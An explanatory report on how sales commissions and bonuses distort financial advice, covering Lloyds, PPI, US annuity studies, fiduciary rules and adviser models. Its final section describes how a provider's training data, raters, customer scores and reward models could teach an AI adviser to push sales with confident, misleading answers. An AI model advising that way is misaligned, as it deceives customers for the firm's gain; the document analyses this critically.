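Lloyds also began a past business review of the 420 advisers it considered the highest risk, about 12% of the total. In the early results, 54% of their files were graded potentially unsuitable, and the bank expected 14% of all the files to prove unsuitable once it had spoken to customers. That is a serious failure rate, but it applies only to the riskiest advisers, and the FCA gave no comparable figure for the rest. The FCA fined the bank for poor systems and controls, and did not have to prove that the bonuses had caused any particular bad sale.

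### Why the figures looked healthy

In November 2011, Lloyds' internal auditors described the bank's information on sales performance and quality as "robust", but said it was not detailed enough to show how pay might affect sellers' behaviour.

Until July 2011, Lloyds TSB calculated advisers' pass rates by assuming that any sale its software had not selected for checking was suitable. If an adviser made 100 sales and the bank checked two, both of which failed, his recorded pass rate was 98%. Counting only the checked sales would have given a rate of zero. Neither figure is a good estimate, since two sales are too few and the software chose ones that looked risky, but the bank used only the 98% in his score.

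The pay committee then looked mainly at how many advisers had failed the gateway. It did not know how lenient the gateway was, so it could not tell whether a low number meant good advice or an easy test. Monthly reports could also show an adviser as green or amber even when several of his sales were unsuitable. The reports did not flag sudden jumps in an individual adviser's sales, which might have revealed a rush just before a deadline.

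Asking customers about a sale was little help if firms asked the wrong questions. The FSA criticised one firm for relying on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the seller had explained the product's main features and limitations. A borrower who had never heard of an exclusion for the self-employed could honestly answer yes, because they wouldn't know the seller had left it out.

Managers could see the revenue from a PPI sale at once, but the harm, as with pensions, could take years to appear. Until a self-employed borrower lost her income and tried to claim, her policy counted as a completed sale with no complaint or claim, and her premiums added to the profit. If she never tried to claim, she might never find out that it didn't cover her. Rejected claims would have been one of the earliest warnings, but the FSA found that some insurance sellers did not examine them for each member of staff.

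### What had changed by 2014

In March 2014 the FCA reported that all the largest retail banks had replaced or significantly changed their incentive schemes. Three had removed the direct link to sales from some or all of their schemes. Where the largest banks still linked pay to sales, fewer than 10% of schemes had a high-risk feature.

Progress was slower at other firms. More than 400 of them completed an online questionnaire between July and October 2013, covering nearly 800 schemes. Of those schemes, 56% had at least one high-risk feature and 26% had a retrospective accelerator, although many firms planned to remove theirs. The FCA estimated that about one in ten firms with sales teams had high-risk features and did not seem to be controlling them. These figures are based on the firms' own answers, and the FCA suspected that some had acted only because they received the questionnaire.

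Many firms had moved to a "balanced scorecard", which bases the bonus on several measures. At one firm, sales counted for a quarter of the bonus, and the rest depended on independent checks of sales quality, customer service, and results such as cancellations and complaints. In many other schemes that firms called balanced, sales still determined more than half of the bonus. Managers also had more discretion over who received a bonus, which they could use to favour the people who sold most.

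Martin Wheatley, then the FCA's chief executive, wrote in the foreword that PPI bonuses had "certainly helped to drive widespread mis-selling". The bonus rules and the FSA's enforcement cases make that very likely, but the regulators never compared sellers who earned bonuses with sellers on flat salaries offering the same policy to similar customers. The 2014 review counted risky schemes and better controls, but did not measure whether customers got more suitable products. The FCA also worried that firms would replace bonuses with other pressures, such as sales targets. A seller on a fixed salary whose manager expects PPI on half of all loans still has a reason not to ask whether the borrower is self-employed.

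## What do US annuity sales show about how far commission moves advice?

British regulators never measured how much advice changed when advisers' pay changed. American economists have come closer by studying variable annuities, retirement products that combine investment and insurance. US insurers must publish the commission they offer on each one, so researchers can check whether brokers sell more of those with higher commissions. In 2015 the government proposed making these brokers fiduciaries, so researchers could also track what happened to sales after the proposal.

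### How a broker sells a variable annuity

Suppose a woman close to retirement takes $100,000 of savings to a broker, who recommends a variable annuity. The insurer pays the broker's firm a commission, usually a percentage of what she invests. At 6%, that is $6,000. The insurer recovers this money through her annual charges over the following years instead of deducting it upfront, so she may never notice it.

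Those charges cover a death benefit, administration, distribution and the fees of the funds she chooses, called subaccounts. Egan, Ge and Tang (2020) found in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that the basic annual charges averaged 2.23% and ranged from 0.25% to 4.20%, excluding any optional guarantees and the surrender charge for early withdrawal.

Even two versions of the same annuity can be hard to compare. In 2012 the insurer Prudential sold its Premier Retirement annuity in an L version and a C version, with the same 59 subaccounts and the same optional benefits. The main insurance charge was 1.55% a year on the L version, which locked the customer in for four years, and 1.60% on the C version, which had no lock-up. The difference is $50 a year on $100,000, so the choice depends mostly on whether the customer might need the money soon. The upfront commission was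 5.5% on the L version and 2% on the C version, so the broker's side earned $3,500 more on a $100,000 sale of the L version. In the last quarter of 2012 Prudential sold $3.18 billion of the L version and $240 million of the C version. Many customers may have been right to choose the L version, but few could have known how much more the people recommending it earned from the sale.

### The MetLife replacements

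A broker can earn a second commission when a customer exchanges an existing annuity for a new one. In May 2016 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers, fined MetLife Securities $20 million over such exchanges and ordered it to pay customers $5 million.

FINRA concluded from a random sample that 72% of the 35,500 replacement applications MetLife Securities approved between 2009 and 2014 misstated or omitted at least one important fact about the customer's existing annuity, according to ThinkAdvisor's *MetLife Securities to Pay $25M to FINRA Over ‘Negligent’ VA Replacements* (2016). Retirement Income Journal's *FINRA fines MetLife $20 million for VA replacement misconduct* (2016) reports that the firm told customers their old annuity cost more than the new one when the old one cost less.

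FINRA noted that each misstatement or omission made the new annuity look better, although it was typically more expensive. Careless form-filling would normally produce some mistakes in the other direction too, but FINRA called the conduct negligent and did not allege a deliberate scheme. MetLife earned at least $152 million in commission from this business over six years, according to The Palm Beach Post's *MetLife to pay $25 million in second-largest FINRA fine ever* (2016). That is about $4,300 for each approved application. The total commission was six times what MetLife paid in fines and compensation. MetLife neither admitted nor denied the charges.

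### A dollar for the broker and a dollar for the customer

Measuring how much commission matters across a whole market takes data from more than one firm. Egan and colleagues collected quarterly sales of 2,199 variable annuities from 98 insurers, from 2005 to mid-2020, and copied the commission rates by hand from the insurers' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Upfront commissions ranged from 0% to over 10% of the sum invested. On a $100,000 investment, moving from an annuity at the 10th percentile of commission rates to one at the 90th would raise the commission from about $3,000 to about $8,000.

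Their method relies on the fact that the insurer pays the commission. If two annuities have the same charges, funds and guarantees, but one pays the broker 5% and the other 7%, a customer has no reason to prefer either. If the second one consistently sells more, the brokers' preference is the likely explanation. How sales respond to annual charges, with commission held constant, shows the influence of the customer's interest. In simplified form, the study estimated

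ln(sales) = α × annual charges + γ × commission + other features

where the other features include the guarantees, the number and past performance of the subaccounts, the length of the lock-up, and which insurer sold the annuity in which quarter. The economists expected α to be negative and γ to be positive, and both were.

A cut of one percentage point in annual charges was associated with 42% more sales, and a rise of one point in commission with 18% more. These figures can't be compared directly, because the customer pays the charges every year and the broker receives the upfront commission once. To compare them, Egan and colleagues assumed that she keeps the annuity for 15 years, and discounted future charges at 8% a year. On those assumptions, a one-point cut in annual charges is worth 8.56% of her investment today, so a saving worth 1% of her investment is associated with about 4.9%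 more sales (42 divided by 8.56).

For a $100,000 annuity, an extra $1,000 in commission was therefore associated with 18% more sales, while a $1,000 saving for the customer was associated with 4.9% more. Sales were nearly four times as sensitive to the broker's commission as to the customer's costs. To sell 18% more, an insurer could pay brokers another $1,000 or charge customers about $3,700 less, so it had good reason to compete on commission, as British pension companies did around 1990.

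The ratio is high partly because customers who cannot compare charges respond weakly to them, so it does not show that four sales in five were bad or that brokers cared four times as much about themselves as about their customers. It also varies with the assumed holding period and discount rate. The same estimates give a ratio of about 2.2 if the customer keeps the annuity for only seven years, and about 4.8 with a discount rate of 4% over 15 years. An earlier draft by Egan and colleagues put the ratio at five. Given this variation, "several times as sensitive" is a safer description than any exact figure.

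Annuities with high commissions might sell more because they are better in ways the data missed. To check this, the economists compared versions of the same annuity, like Prudential's two, that were on sale in the same quarter. An extra percentage point of commission still went with about 14% more sales. They also looked at differences in commission that were probably unrelated to demand for the annuity, such as those linked to what the insurer had paid its agents on ordinary life insurance the year before the annuity's launch. Those estimates were larger than the original ones.

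Annuities that paid higher commissions were also worse on most available measures. They tended to have higher charges, fewer subaccounts and poorer past returns. Among brokerages owned by insurers, those whose parent company sold more expensive annuities received more complaints about annuities. An increase of one standard deviation in average charges was associated with 53% more complaints per broker. The data did not link complaints to particular annuities, but they give little sign that customers got something valuable for the higher charges.

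### Objections from the industry

Sheryl Moore runs Wink, a research firm that serves insurance companies. In September 2020 she attacked the first draft on several grounds, some of them good, in *Flawed Study Captures the Variable Annuity Industry's Attention* (Moore, 2020).

She objects that prospectuses list the maximum commission, which insurers rarely pay. She knew of no variable annuity paying more than 8%, but the highest rate in the data was 16%. Egan and colleagues reply that they found some of the actual contracts between insurers and brokers, and that the rates matched those in the prospectuses. They also argue that random errors in the commission figures would make the effect look smaller than it is. That is true, but the errors may not be random, because the gap between the maximum and actual rates could be larger for some kinds of annuity than for others. They concede in a footnote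 that such errors could bias the result either way. Their best answer is the estimates based on life insurance commissions, which the errors should affect less.

Moore also points out that the insurer pays the brokerage firm, which takes a share and decides what the individual adviser receives. The study therefore measures how sales respond to the insurer's whole payment, not just the adviser's share. Its estimates still show that sales follow that payment, and a firm can respond to it through the products it offers and promotes, even if the adviser's share hardly varies.

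Moore's remaining complaint about the data is that insurers' employees and independent brokers work under different conditions. Employees usually earn lower commissions because the insurer also pays for their office, training and benefits. When the economists separated the two groups, sales through the insurers' own brokers responded more strongly to annual charges than sales through independent brokers. The insurers' brokers also appeared to respond less to commission, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. Moore attributes such differences to the small range of products these brokers can sell, which the economists cannot rule out.

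### What happened after the 2016 fiduciary rule

In February 2015 President Obama announced a plan to make brokers and insurance agents act as fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. The Department of Labor, which oversees workplace pensions, issued the rule in April 2016. Brokers could still take commission, but only if their firm or the insurer accepted a duty to the customer, disclosed its conflicts of interest and adopted policies to limit them. The rule would also make it easier for customers to sue.

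Firms began to change before the rule took effect. Between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, sales of the most expensive quarter of variable annuities fell by 52%, while sales of the cheapest quarter fell by 9%. Total variable annuity sales fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion. Customers instead bought more fixed indexed annuities, which credit a return linked to a stock index and guarantee a minimum, so combined sales of the two types fell by only 5%.

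Moore attributes the decline to insurers having to rewrite their sales systems, which distracted them all from selling. That could explain a general fall in sales, but not why sales of expensive annuities fell so much more than sales of cheap ones. She also quotes an industry figure showing a 9% fall in variable annuity sales, but this compares 2016 with 2017, after most of the drop had happened. More usefully, she observes that many brokerages stopped offering L-type annuities that combined a short lock-up with a lifetime income guarantee, because they doubted that these were suitable. Individual advisers at those firms may have had no choice.

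Sales became about twice as sensitive to annual charges after the rule. But commission still influenced the choice between annuities with similar charges and features as much as before. Egan and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the rule created a legal risk for brokers who sold expensive, inferior products, but little risk for those who chose whichever of two similar annuities paid more commission.

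The timing is consistent with the rule having caused the change, but it applied nationwide at once, so there were no unaffected states for comparison. Average charges were already falling before 2015. They dropped sharply below their earlier trend in 2016 and 2017, then gradually returned to it by early 2020. The rule may therefore have brought forward some changes that were coming anyway.

### Did customers gain?

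Lower sales of expensive annuities do not prove that customers were better off, since some may have lost access to advice. To estimate the overall effect, Egan and colleagues built a model in which the broker picks the annuity with the highest value of

ω × (commission − cost of selling) + (1 − ω) × value to the customer

where ω is the weight on the broker's own profit. The sales figures suggest that before 2016, brokers behaved as if they would accept a loss of $4.40 to the customer, in today's money, for an extra dollar of commission. From 2016 they behaved as if they would accept a loss of only $1.90.

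According to the model, customers' risk-adjusted returns rose by up to 0.3 percentage points a year, or $300 on $100,000. About two-thirds of that came from lower charges. Part of the gain depends on customers who switched to fixed indexed annuities. The model treats all of these annuities as one product and estimates its value from its sales, which is a weak basis for judging whether the switch was good for customers. It also assumes that the unmeasured qualities of each annuity stayed the same.

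The study had no data on where people who stopped buying annuities put their money instead. If 95 of every 100 customers gain 0.3 points a year, the five who stopped buying would each have to lose more than 5.7 points a year to outweigh that gain. Losses that large seem unlikely for most of them. The earlier draft put the gain at 0.92 points and the break-even loss at 17. Because the revision cut the estimated gain by two-thirds, its size deserves much less confidence than the observed fall in sales of expensive annuities.

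Brokers had warned that a fiduciary rule would leave small savers without advice. The study found no extra fall in sales of annuities with low minimum investments, but its data did not show how much each customer invested, so this is only an indirect test of the warning.

### Comparing brokers across state borders

Courts in some US states had long treated brokers as fiduciaries, while those in neighbouring states had not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses this difference to provide the comparison group that the national rule lacked.

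In the 2019 version of their paper, Bhattacharya and colleagues used records of every annuity that one of the five largest companies in the market sold from 2008 to 2015, including where the customer and the adviser were. They compared brokers in counties on either side of a state border, where customers are likely to be similar but the brokers' legal duties differ. They then made the same comparison for registered investment advisers, who owe a fiduciary duty everywhere. On most measures, the registered advisers' sales did not differ across the border, as they should have if customers on one side simply wanted different annuities.

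Variable annuities made up about three-quarters of a typical broker's annuity sales. The fiduciary duty reduced that share by about nine percentage points, as customers bought fixed indexed annuities instead. Each type suits some people better, so this shift is not clearly a gain. Customers who still bought variable annuities did benefit, because theirs had lower fees and a wider choice of investments. In the 2025 version of the paper, the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, close to the estimate Egan and colleagues reached by a quite different method. The duty also reduced affected firms' entry into the market by 16%.

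A fiduciary duty could improve average advice merely by raising costs. The added legal fees and paperwork would cause some brokerages to close, and if those happened to give the worst advice, the average would improve even though nobody had changed a recommendation. Opponents of fiduciary rules argue that higher costs are the main effect. Supporters think the duty makes bad advice in particular more expensive, for instance by making it easier to sue over, so some brokers improve and others leave.

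In the economists' model, a duty that drives out competitors who profit from bad advice can attract new brokerages that give good advice, but higher costs alone cannot. The two explanations therefore predict different changes in the spread of annuity values, so the economists examined the whole spread as well as the average. In 2019 they found evidence that advice itself had changed. In a January 2020 revision, Bhattacharya and colleagues went further and attributed the improvement to a direct constraint on low-quality advice. In the abstract of the latest version, they conclude more cautiously that both effects matter, and their simulations suggest that a stricter national duty would improve advice further but leave fewer firms in the market.

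The study covers one company's annuities and a duty of loyalty that judges developed case by case, which may work differently from a detailed federal rule. Still, the duty changed what brokers recommended even though they still earned commission.

### The law in late 2026

The 2016 rule took partial effect in June 2017, but the department had hardly begun to enforce it when a federal appeals court struck it down in March 2018 for exceeding the department's powers. Many firms kept the changes they had already made. *SEC Commissioner To VA Sellers* (Bailey, 2021) quotes an industry lobbyist who said companies had looked at their new policies and decided they were treating clients better. Going back would also have been risky because more states were writing their own rules.

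The main federal standard for brokers is now the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in force since 30 June 2020. It requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation. InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC's Reg BI at year 5* lists its four parts as disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance. The rule covers variable annuities because they are securities, and it allows commission. The sales data in both annuity studies end too early to show whether the rule has had an effect like the 2016 proposal's.

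State regulators have a similar rule for annuities, including the fixed ones that the SEC does not regulate as securities. Their national association revised its model rule in February 2020 to bar sellers from putting their own financial interest ahead of the customer's. By August 2025 every state except New York had adopted the revisions, according to NAIC (2025). New York's stricter rule lets a seller consider "only the interests of the consumer", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Working Group Approves Annuity Sales Model Rule*.

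CFP Board, which certifies American financial planners, objected in May 2026 that the model rule does not make sellers fiduciaries and leaves cash and non-cash pay out of its definition of a material conflict of interest (CFP Board, 2026). Sellers must explain how they are paid, but for a fixed annuity nobody has to identify and manage the conflict that the commission creates. The board asked the regulators to start again.

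The Department of Labor tried again in April 2024 with a rule that would have made more brokers and insurance agents fiduciaries. Two Texas courts suspended it that July, before it took effect, and struck it down in March 2026. The Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026) notice restored the text of a 1975 test, under which advisers are fiduciaries only if they meet five conditions, including giving advice regularly. It also reprinted a 2020 exemption that lets fiduciaries take commission if they act in the customer's best interest and disclose their conflicts. The exemption does not cover advice given solely by software on a website. On 18 March the Department of Labor (2026) said it had no current plans for a new rule.

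In April the department also reinstated a 2005 letter on "rollovers", in which people move their savings out of a workplace pension plan. Mercer, a benefits consultancy, says a one-time recommendation to roll over savings is generally not fiduciary advice under the 1975 test. A broker who meets a retiring worker once and persuades her to move her workplace savings into a variable annuity therefore usually owes her no fiduciary duty under federal pension law, though the broker must still follow Regulation Best Interest and the state's annuity rule.

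## Why does paying for sales distort advice even when advisers mean no harm?

American law still lets most annuity sellers take commission, provided they put the customer's interest first. Whether advisers can do both depends on how commission affects what they recommend. Economists have studied this with simple models and with undercover customers.

### A decision rule

Suppose a broker can recommend either of two annuities to a customer with $100,000. Annuity A is better for her and pays 1% commission. Annuity B pays 7%. For simplicity, the broker keeps the whole commission. He recommends B when

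extra commission > weight × customer's loss

where the loss is how much worse off B leaves her, in today's money, and the weight is how much he minds each dollar she loses, compared with a dollar of his own.

B pays the broker $6,000 more in commission. If B costs her $10,000, a broker who gives her loss a weight of 0.5 counts it as $5,000 and recommends B. A broker with a weight of 0.8 counts it as $8,000 and recommends A. The trade-off that Egan and colleagues estimated from annuity sales implies a weight of about 0.23 before 2016 and 0.53 afterwards.

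Even a broker who cares more about his customers than about himself will give some bad advice under this rule. Imagine 100 customers, for whom B ranges evenly from $10,000 better than A to $10,000 worse. If both annuities paid him the same, he would recommend B to the 50 people it suits. With the extra $6,000 and a weight of 2, he also recommends B to anyone who would lose less than $3,000 by choosing it, which adds 15 customers who would have been better off with A. In these close cases, he can find respectable reasons for either choice and may never notice that he favors B.

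He also has to estimate the loss. If B will cost a customer $10,000 but he never asked when she would need the money, he might estimate only $2,500. Even giving her interests twice the weight of his own, he would then count the loss as $5,000 and wrongly recommend B. Checking the estimate would have taken time and could only have lost him commission.

### When the firm pays for one task and needs two

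In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that combine several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task and ties pay to it, the employee shifts effort towards that task and away from the others. When the neglected tasks matter enough, a flat salary can be better than a bonus, even though employees may work less hard.

Suppose a seller has 30 hours a week for meetings and earns £50 a sale. If he spends an hour with each customer, he sees 30 people, sells to half of them and earns £750. If he spends another half-hour with each customer checking what cover they already have, he sees 20 people, and ten of them want to buy. The checks show that two of those ten don't need the policy, so he makes eight sales and earns £400. A busy seller can drop the checks without deciding to mislead anyone.

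Firms may have to pay fines and compensation for bad sales, so Inderst and Ottaviani asked why a firm would tolerate them. In their model, an agent works to find a customer and then gets imperfect information about whether the product suits that person. The firm sees only whether he made a sale and, sometimes, a later complaint. If he sells nothing, the firm can't tell whether he was idle or found someone and advised against buying. It needs commission to make him look for customers, but the commission also tempts him to sell to people the product may not suit.

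To counter the temptation, the firm also pays a salary, which he keeps if he sells nothing but loses, along with the commission, if a bad sale comes to light. Let q be the probability that the product suits the customer and d the probability that the firm detects a bad sale. The agent recommends the product when

(salary + commission) × [1 − d × (1 − q)] > salary

An adviser who earns a £2,000 salary and a £500 commission, and whose firm detects half of bad sales, sells only if he thinks the product is at least 60% likely to suit the customer. If the firm detects only a quarter of bad sales, that threshold falls to 20%. If the firm still detects half but doubles the commission, the threshold falls to about 33%.

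The firm could restore the threshold by raising the salary, but a strict standard is expensive. A careful agent closes fewer sales, so he needs a larger commission to make the search worthwhile, and then a larger salary to offset the larger commission. The firm therefore settles for a looser standard, under which it loses money on its least suitable sales once it counts the expected penalties. It tolerates these losses because preventing them would cost more. An owner who did her own selling would have no agent to motivate, so she would turn those customers away.

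In the model, the standard falls when customers are harder to find, when bad sales are rarely discovered and when penalties are low. It rises if one employee finds the customers and another advises them. Finding customers was a large part of the job for the pension salesmen who left notices on miners' windscreens. The need to find customers can't explain the bonuses for selling PPI, because the borrower was usually already talking to the lender about a loan. High profits and a low expected cost of bad sales are more likely reasons for those bonuses.

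The basic model probably understates the harm. It assumes that customers cannot see the commission but correctly guess how good the advice is on average, and so refuse to pay more than a product recommended on that advice is worth to them. Many people who gave up workplace pensions did not allow for the possibility of biased advice. *How (not) to Pay for Advice*, also by Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), argues that commission may let providers exploit customers who are naive about the conflict of interest. Commission can also be part of an efficient contract with wary customers, according to the paper, although the advice is still biased.

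Commission does not always make advice worse. In *Misselling (financial) products* (Inderst, 2010), an agent works for commission under the threat of dismissal, and higher commission goes with better advice up to a limit. This is plausibly because a well-paid agent has more to lose from being dismissed.

### Undercover customers in India and Boston

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, the economists Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) observed advice directly by training auditors to visit life insurance agents in India and ask for it, following a script. The agents could recommend term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies during the period covered, or whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings.

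For most buyers, whole life insurance provided less cover and a smaller payout than buying term insurance and saving the difference. At one large insurer, a 35-year-old man could pay 15,140 rupees a year for ten years for a whole life policy that gave him about 200,000 rupees of cover during that time and 137,782 rupees at the end. If he instead bought term insurance for 3,409 rupees a year and put the rest into government savings certificates at 8%, he would have ten times as much cover and finish with 169,942 rupees, 23% more.

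Agents earned more from selling whole life insurance, the worse choice. In one sales partnership, first-year commission could reach 35% of the premium on whole life and 25% on term insurance. At those rates, an agent would earn about 5,300 rupees on the whole life policy and 850 on the term policy, given the premiums above.

In 60 pilot visits, the auditors described needs that term insurance would meet, and the agents gave correct advice 9% of the time. In the later experiments, 60% to 90% of agents, depending on the script, recommended products that were strictly worse than an available alternative.

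One defence of whole life insurance is that its penalties for missed payments force people to save. To address this, the economists had the auditors ask for cheap cover against risk and say they did not want a savings product. Agents often replied that the customer would probably outlive a term policy, so the premiums would be "wasted".

In another experiment, the economists randomly varied which policy suited the customer and which one the customer asked about first. Agents responded to the customer's mistaken preference as much as to the customer's needs, even when the more suitable policy paid a higher commission. The simple decision rule can't explain this because it leaves out the risk of losing the sale. Suppose both policies pay a commission of 4,000 rupees, and a customer who wants whole life has a 90% chance of buying it but only a 30% chance of accepting term insurance instead.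 The agent then earns an average of 3,600 rupees by recommending whole life and 1,200 by recommending term insurance. Paying agents only for completed sales rewards them for agreeing with customers, even if commissions are equal.

Agents gave better advice when the auditor mentioned having already spoken to a rival agent. A rival who has already talked to the customer may expose a bad recommendation. This differs from the competition in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, where more rivals can worsen advice by making customers scarce.

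All the agents in the Indian study worked for commission, so the study has no comparison with agents on a flat salary. Some of the agents studied may have sincerely believed that term premiums were wasted. But ignorance about insurance would not explain why they recommended one type of policy much less after a new rule made them disclose their commission on it, and turned to whole life, where the commission was higher and still hidden.

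In the American study, *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) gave auditors different portfolios to show to advisers, so that they could separate bad advice from self-interested advice. Some auditors chased funds with high recent returns, a mistake that suits an adviser who earns money when clients trade. Others held either a lot of their employer's stock or a diversified set of cheap index funds, which track a market. Neither of those portfolios brings an adviser much income.

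*Middle Class Economics Forum* (Schoar, 2015), a statement on the research, describes more than 250 visits in which professional mystery shoppers in and around Boston sought advice on retirement savings. Advisers encouraged index funds in 7.5% of sessions and strongly pushed actively managed funds, which charge more, in 50%. They generally failed to correct the shoppers' mistakes and tended to exaggerate the ones that made expensive funds easier to sell. They recommended active funds even to shoppers who arrived with a cheap, diversified portfolio.

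The advisers' errors therefore tended to favour their own income. Advisers with a fiduciary duty gave less biased advice, but in the US they also tend to charge clients a fee instead of taking commission, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the duty. It also does not show what the advisers believed, because someone convinced that active managers beat the market would recommend active funds too.

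### Advisers who buy what they sell

Advisers' own investments are one indication of what they believe. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) examined Canadian records in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* and found that advisers typically invested their own money as they told their clients to. Both groups traded often, chased past returns and preferred expensive funds.

A 2018 draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commission, had no fiduciary duty and could recommend any mutual fund. The funds they bought for themselves charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for their clients' funds. They held 1.2% of their own money in index funds, compared with 1.5% for their clients. After adjustment for risk, both groups earned about 3% a year less than they would have by tracking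 the market.

To test whether clients already had these tastes and chose advisers who shared them, the economists followed clients whose adviser died, retired or left the industry. Before the change, about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with the future adviser's own. Afterwards the overlap rose more than fourfold, to nearly what it had been with the old adviser.

The economists found little sign that advisers bought expensive funds for themselves just to reassure clients. More than 400 advisers left the industry during the period, and nearly 90% of them kept their portfolio at the firm. They went on buying active funds that were about as expensive as before, compared with similar funds. While still working, the average adviser would have earned 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying the clients' portfolios exactly, so advisers do not seem to have kept the better investments for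 themselves.

The decision rule hardly applies to these advisers, because they believed B was the better product and so saw no loss to weigh against the commission. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that removing conflicts of interest may reduce the cost of advice by less than policymakers hope.

The Canadian evidence still shows some self-interest. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier draft of the study, found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. Advisers also collected commission on their own purchases, which made expensive funds cheaper for them than for anyone else. And because they all worked in a commission system, the study can't show what advisers would believe, or who would become one, if the pay were different.

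### How sincere bad advice spreads

Commission can fill a profession with advisers who sincerely believe in the wrong product, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 50 new advisers honestly prefer product A and 50 prefer product B, which pays more commission. Each year, 40% of the first group and 10% of the second quit because they can't earn a living. After three years, about 11 of the first group and 36 of the second remain, so 77% of the remaining advisers prefer B. A firm speeds this up if it promotes the advisers who sell the most or hires people like them.

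The Canadian records fit part of this account. Advisers with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of staying in business for another year, against 81.2% for those with five or fewer. Advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than their colleagues. The market was clearly not driving them out of business, although the figures do not show that higher commission kept them in it.

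Training may also distort advice, especially when recruits are as inexperienced as some of the British pension sellers were. But in Canada, people who became advisers had already chased returns and bought expensive funds before they started, and they did so slightly less afterwards, so the firms seem to have taught them very little. Those advisers ran their own practices under a firm's brand. Training may matter more in a tied sales force, where the company chooses the products and writes the script.

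Sellers may also imitate successful colleagues, copying a phrase that closes sales without realising that it works by distracting customers from the price. Canadian advisers show little sign of copying each other's choice of funds. When an adviser bought a new fund, there was a 45% chance that one of his own clients bought it in the same month. For the clients of another adviser picked at random, even at the same firm, the chance never exceeded 4%. Sales techniques could still spread in an office where sellers hear each other's calls, but the Canadian data contain no conversations.

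### Comparing the three scandals

Pensions, PPI and annuities put advisers in similar positions, with one important difference in the alternative to a sale.

| | UK personal pensions | PPI | US variable annuities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller earned from the better alternative | Nothing, if the customer stayed in the employer's scheme | Nothing extra, if the borrower took only the loan | Often a smaller commission |
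| Pay that customers rarely saw | Commission, often above the old industry maximum | The lender's large share of the premium, and staff bonuses | A higher commission on one version of the same annuity |
| Why the product was hard to judge | Its value depended on decades of returns and charges | Exclusions, and a price hidden in the loan repayment | Several layers of charges and optional guarantees |
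| When the harm appeared | Often at retirement | When a claim failed, if the customer ever made one | Gradually, through charges |
| Weakness in the records | Incomplete forms about customers' circumstances | Some firms did not trace rejected claims to the seller | Errors in MetLife's replacement forms that favoured the new annuity |

Slow feedback and poor records made bad sales hard to detect, which in Inderst and Ottaviani's model lowers the standard of advice. They also affect honest advisers, who learn little from mistakes that customers discover 20 years later. The people checking the advice often relied on records made during the sale. At Lloyds, which sold other kinds of insurance under a similar bonus system, managers even counted unchecked sales as suitable.

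Equal commissions on all annuities would remove a broker's reason to prefer one of them. They would not remove the bias towards selling something, which affected personal pensions and payment protection insurance (PPI). Even if all personal pensions had paid the same commission, a salesman would have earned nothing for telling a nurse to stay in her employer's scheme. A PPI seller would likewise have earned nothing for telling a borrower that they needed no cover.

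The harm also took different forms. Pension redress averaged about £6,900 a customer, while PPI payments averaged less than £1,900 but went to seven times as many people. Annuity sales led to fines and lawsuits but no comparable compensation programme.

### Testing the rival explanations

Poor regulation could explain the pension scandal, when the supervisors were new and short of staff, but PPI mis-selling continued for years under a single, established regulator. Weak supervision also does not explain why errors like those in MetLife's forms all favoured a sale. The comparison of brokers across American state borders suggests that regulation does affect how strongly advisers respond to pay.

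Product design is a more plausible alternative explanation, since some products were poor value for almost everyone and no adviser could have sold them well. But in India, the same insurers also offered good term policies, which their agents passed over. Commission may also determine which designs survive. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models providers that compete to influence the adviser, and Anagol and colleagues suggest that Indian insurers competed more on selling effort than on quality. A few sold whole life policies with compound returns, which are worth far more over several decades, but they did not win much of the market.

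Customers' limited knowledge made bad advice easier to give. In India, advisers were more likely to recommend the wrong policy to auditors who appeared less knowledgeable. But knowledge gave customers little protection elsewhere. Advisers still told the Boston shoppers with sensible portfolios to move into active funds. In Canada, clients who reported moderate or high financial knowledge paid higher fund fees than those who reported little.

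## How could sales incentives enter an AI adviser's training?

Commission influences human advisers because they want or need the money. A chatbot earns nothing from a sale, but the firm decides which of its answers score well in training. The pension provider's interest in transfers could affect its chatbot's advice through the example conversations used in training, the people who rate its answers, the model trained to imitate their ratings, or a reward for each completed sale.

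### From sales transcripts to completed sales

The provider might begin by fine-tuning the model on transcripts from its best salespeople. This makes the model more likely to repeat their misleading phrases as well as their good explanations. Choosing transcripts by sales can bias the model even if all of them contain sound advice. Suppose 1,000 customers ask about moving a pension, and good advisers tell 600 of them to stay where they are. A training set of conversations that ended in a sale leaves out those 600. It includes only customers for whom moving was right, so training on it makes moving the model's usual answer.

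The provider might also pay people to compare pairs of answers. A rater can see whether an answer is clear and confident, but usually can't tell whether the customer will be better off in retirement. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), citing other researchers' work, argue in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* that training on human preferences rewards confident, specific answers over admissions of uncertainty. Raters may therefore prefer an answer that names a fund to one that asks about the customer's guaranteed pension, even though they have no stake in the sale.

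Customers can also act as raters by scoring the conversation when it ends. *RLHS* (2025) warns that this rewards an advice chatbot for raising customers' expectations, because they give the score before they know how their decision turned out. It proposes showing the evaluator, a person or another AI model, a simulation of what happened next before asking for a rating. It takes decades to find out how good a pension was, so a simulated outcome may be the only one available in time for training. But somebody has to choose the simulation's investment returns, and a provider that assumes high returns for its managed fund would reintroduce the bias.

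Human ratings are slow and expensive, so firms commonly train a reward model to imitate the raters and use it to score millions of new answers. The reward model picks up any preference the raters had for persuasive answers and adds errors of its own.

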